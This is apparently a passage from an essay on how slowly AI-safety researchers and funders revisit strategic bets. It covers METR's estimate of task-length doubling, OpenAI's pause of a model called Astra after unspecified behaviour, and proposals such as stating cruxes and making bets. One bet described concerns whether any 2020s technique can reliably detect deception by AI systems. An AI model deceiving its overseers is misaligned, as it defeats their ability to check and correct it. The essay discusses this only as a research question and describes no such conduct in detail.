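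OpenAI's pause on Astra came much faster than the correction of the three bets, but the cases are also very different. A breach leaves computer records, while the evidence that a race was shortened, if any, consists of arguments about what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI also had full control over its own model, could resume work at any time, and had said from the start that it would eventually release Astra. Nobody had to admit that building Astra was a mistake. The quick pause is good evidence that companies can respond to visible accidents, but little evidence of whether they would reverse a strategy.

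### Lags and doublings

A slow correction matters more when AI is advancing quickly. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* estimated that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 3.3 times during a one-year lag, a tenfold increase, and about 17 times during a five-year lag.

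| Lag | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 3 years | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| 5 years | 16.7 | 100,000-fold |

The last row mainly shows why nobody should extend the trend that far. Public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A hundred thousand times that is about 1,400 years of full-time work, and it's not clear what a task that long would be. The trend could also break much earlier, for instance because chips run short or governments step in. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a model that can work ten times longer isn't ten times as dangerous.

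Comparing old lags with new speeds is also a problem because the lag may shrink along with the doubling time. Correction took five or six years when AI was improving more slowly and few people were paying attention. If events now come faster, evidence should too, and many more journalists, regulators and researchers are watching for it. OpenAI's pause came within weeks of the behaviour that prompted it.

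The lag probably won't shrink in proportion, though, because some of the causes of delay have little to do with the speed of AI. People still need time to change careers, and anyone whose savings are in shares of an AI company has as much reason to believe in it as before. A one-year lag would be much shorter than those in the first table. But people would still be correcting a decision about models that complete day-long tasks when the newest models could, on the same trend, complete tasks alone that take more than six weeks of full-time labour. This comparison can't show when a mistake becomes irreversible, but it is a reason to be wary of any plan that relies on noticing and fixing mistakes at the pace of the past decade.

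### What three famous cases leave out

People know about these three bets because they look bad to many observers. They can therefore show how correction can fail, but not how often it does, since a bet that somebody abandons after a week leaves no long argument behind. At a retreat, Kulveit's group discussed why language models were weak at acting as agents and what could be done about it. The group wrote nothing about the discussion, and it is in this history only because Kulveit mentioned it in a comment three years later. There may be many more cases like that.

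The same selection makes the critics look better than they were. Suppose the community makes 100 bets, of which 10 are bad. Critics object early to 8 of the bad bets and to 45 of the 90 good ones, so only about 15 percent of their objections are right. But if later histories cover only the bad bets, the critics will seem to have been right four times out of five while nobody listened.

Those numbers are invented, and nobody has counted the real ones. But failed warnings do exist. In 2015 a journalist who had attended an effective altruist conference warned that speculation about AI was drawing the movement away from global poverty and animal welfare. Eleven years later he wrote that he had obviously been wrong about how important AI would be. His case shows that critics can take as long to correct themselves as the people they criticise. By then he was working for Coefficient Giving, so a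 sceptic could suspect his change of mind for the same reasons people suspect Karnofsky's.

Even Hoffman was partly wrong in 2017, since he thought OpenAI's research probably had little to do with superintelligence. A funder who took his whole post seriously would have worried about distraction as well as a race, and might have concluded that OpenAI wasn't important enough to argue about.

The three cases can support the weaker claim that a public objection, a reasonably thoughtful community and a sincere interest in consequences do not guarantee a prompt review. One clear case is enough to show this, and Open Philanthropy's grant is one, whether or not the money did harm. The grant had critics from the start and a planned review after three years, but outsiders still don't know what the funder concluded.

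### Deciding in advance what would count

Most proposed remedies are meant to settle the terms of a later argument before anyone has a reputation to defend. The best known is Ngo's proposal that people state their cruxes, the beliefs on which a decision depends. He wants individuals to do this in their own names, because no particular person has to answer for a group's statement.

Christiano's work on RLHF shows how written cruxes could have helped. Suppose he had published in 2021 the view that Habryka remembers, that RLHF was unlikely to matter much commercially, and had said what would count against it. He would have had to reconsider in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, when the InstructGPT paper gave direct evidence against that view. He had also expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models. If he had put a date on that prediction, he would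 have had to discuss earlier whether to keep refining plain RLHF. He might have continued in both cases, and OpenAI might have continued without him, but other people could have seen that two of the reasons for the work had weakened.

There is little evidence that such commitments work. Open Philanthropy's planned review shows that setting a date achieves little if nobody outside the organization can insist on a published answer. Marks said his career depended on the belief that Christiano and Leike had not made things worse. This was a clear crux, but he and Ngo had no way to test it, so neither had to concede. Ngo did quickly withdraw his claim about Amodei and the scaling-laws paper, which readers could check. A useful crux probably has to be checkable in the same way, rather than a verdict on a decade of research.

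Bets have the same weakness. In the comments on Ngo's essay, one reader staked $90 against $10 that no technique from the 2020s would come close to reliably detecting deception by AI systems. The bet would be settled by asking Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, in 30 years. Another reader was willing to bet only small sums, partly because the question was probably too vague. A bet that takes 30 years to settle may make people more honest about their confidence, but it won't help them change course in time.

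Other proposals try to fix the lack of credit for restraint. One commenter suggested that people who hold back a dangerous idea could publish a hash of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but can later prove that they had already written it. They could reveal the idea once others had found it. Someone who had considered doing this replied that proving they'd had a good version of the idea would take a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments. Another suggestion was to penalize people for harm, much as a government taxes pollution, because anyone can claim credit for not doing something. That would require estimating harm, and most of these arguments had already stalled over how to do that.

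Ngo is sceptical of plans that depend on getting out in time. He compares them to the plan of an investor who believes the stock market is in a bubble but intends to keep buying while prices rise and sell just before they fall. Most investors who try this fail, and their buying makes the bubble bigger. Similarly, a researcher who joins an AI company intending to leave when it becomes dangerous adds to its progress until then, and has to recognise when to leave while colleagues are trying to do the same. The researcher's plan looks worse than the investor's, because an investor can sell in seconds and loses only money by being late.

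He has set himself a test of the kind he recommends. In August 2026 he thought he was making so much progress on the theory of how agents work that he wanted it to be his main focus for the next year. He said he would reconsider if he had not made significant progress by the end of 2026, but he did not say what would count as significant.
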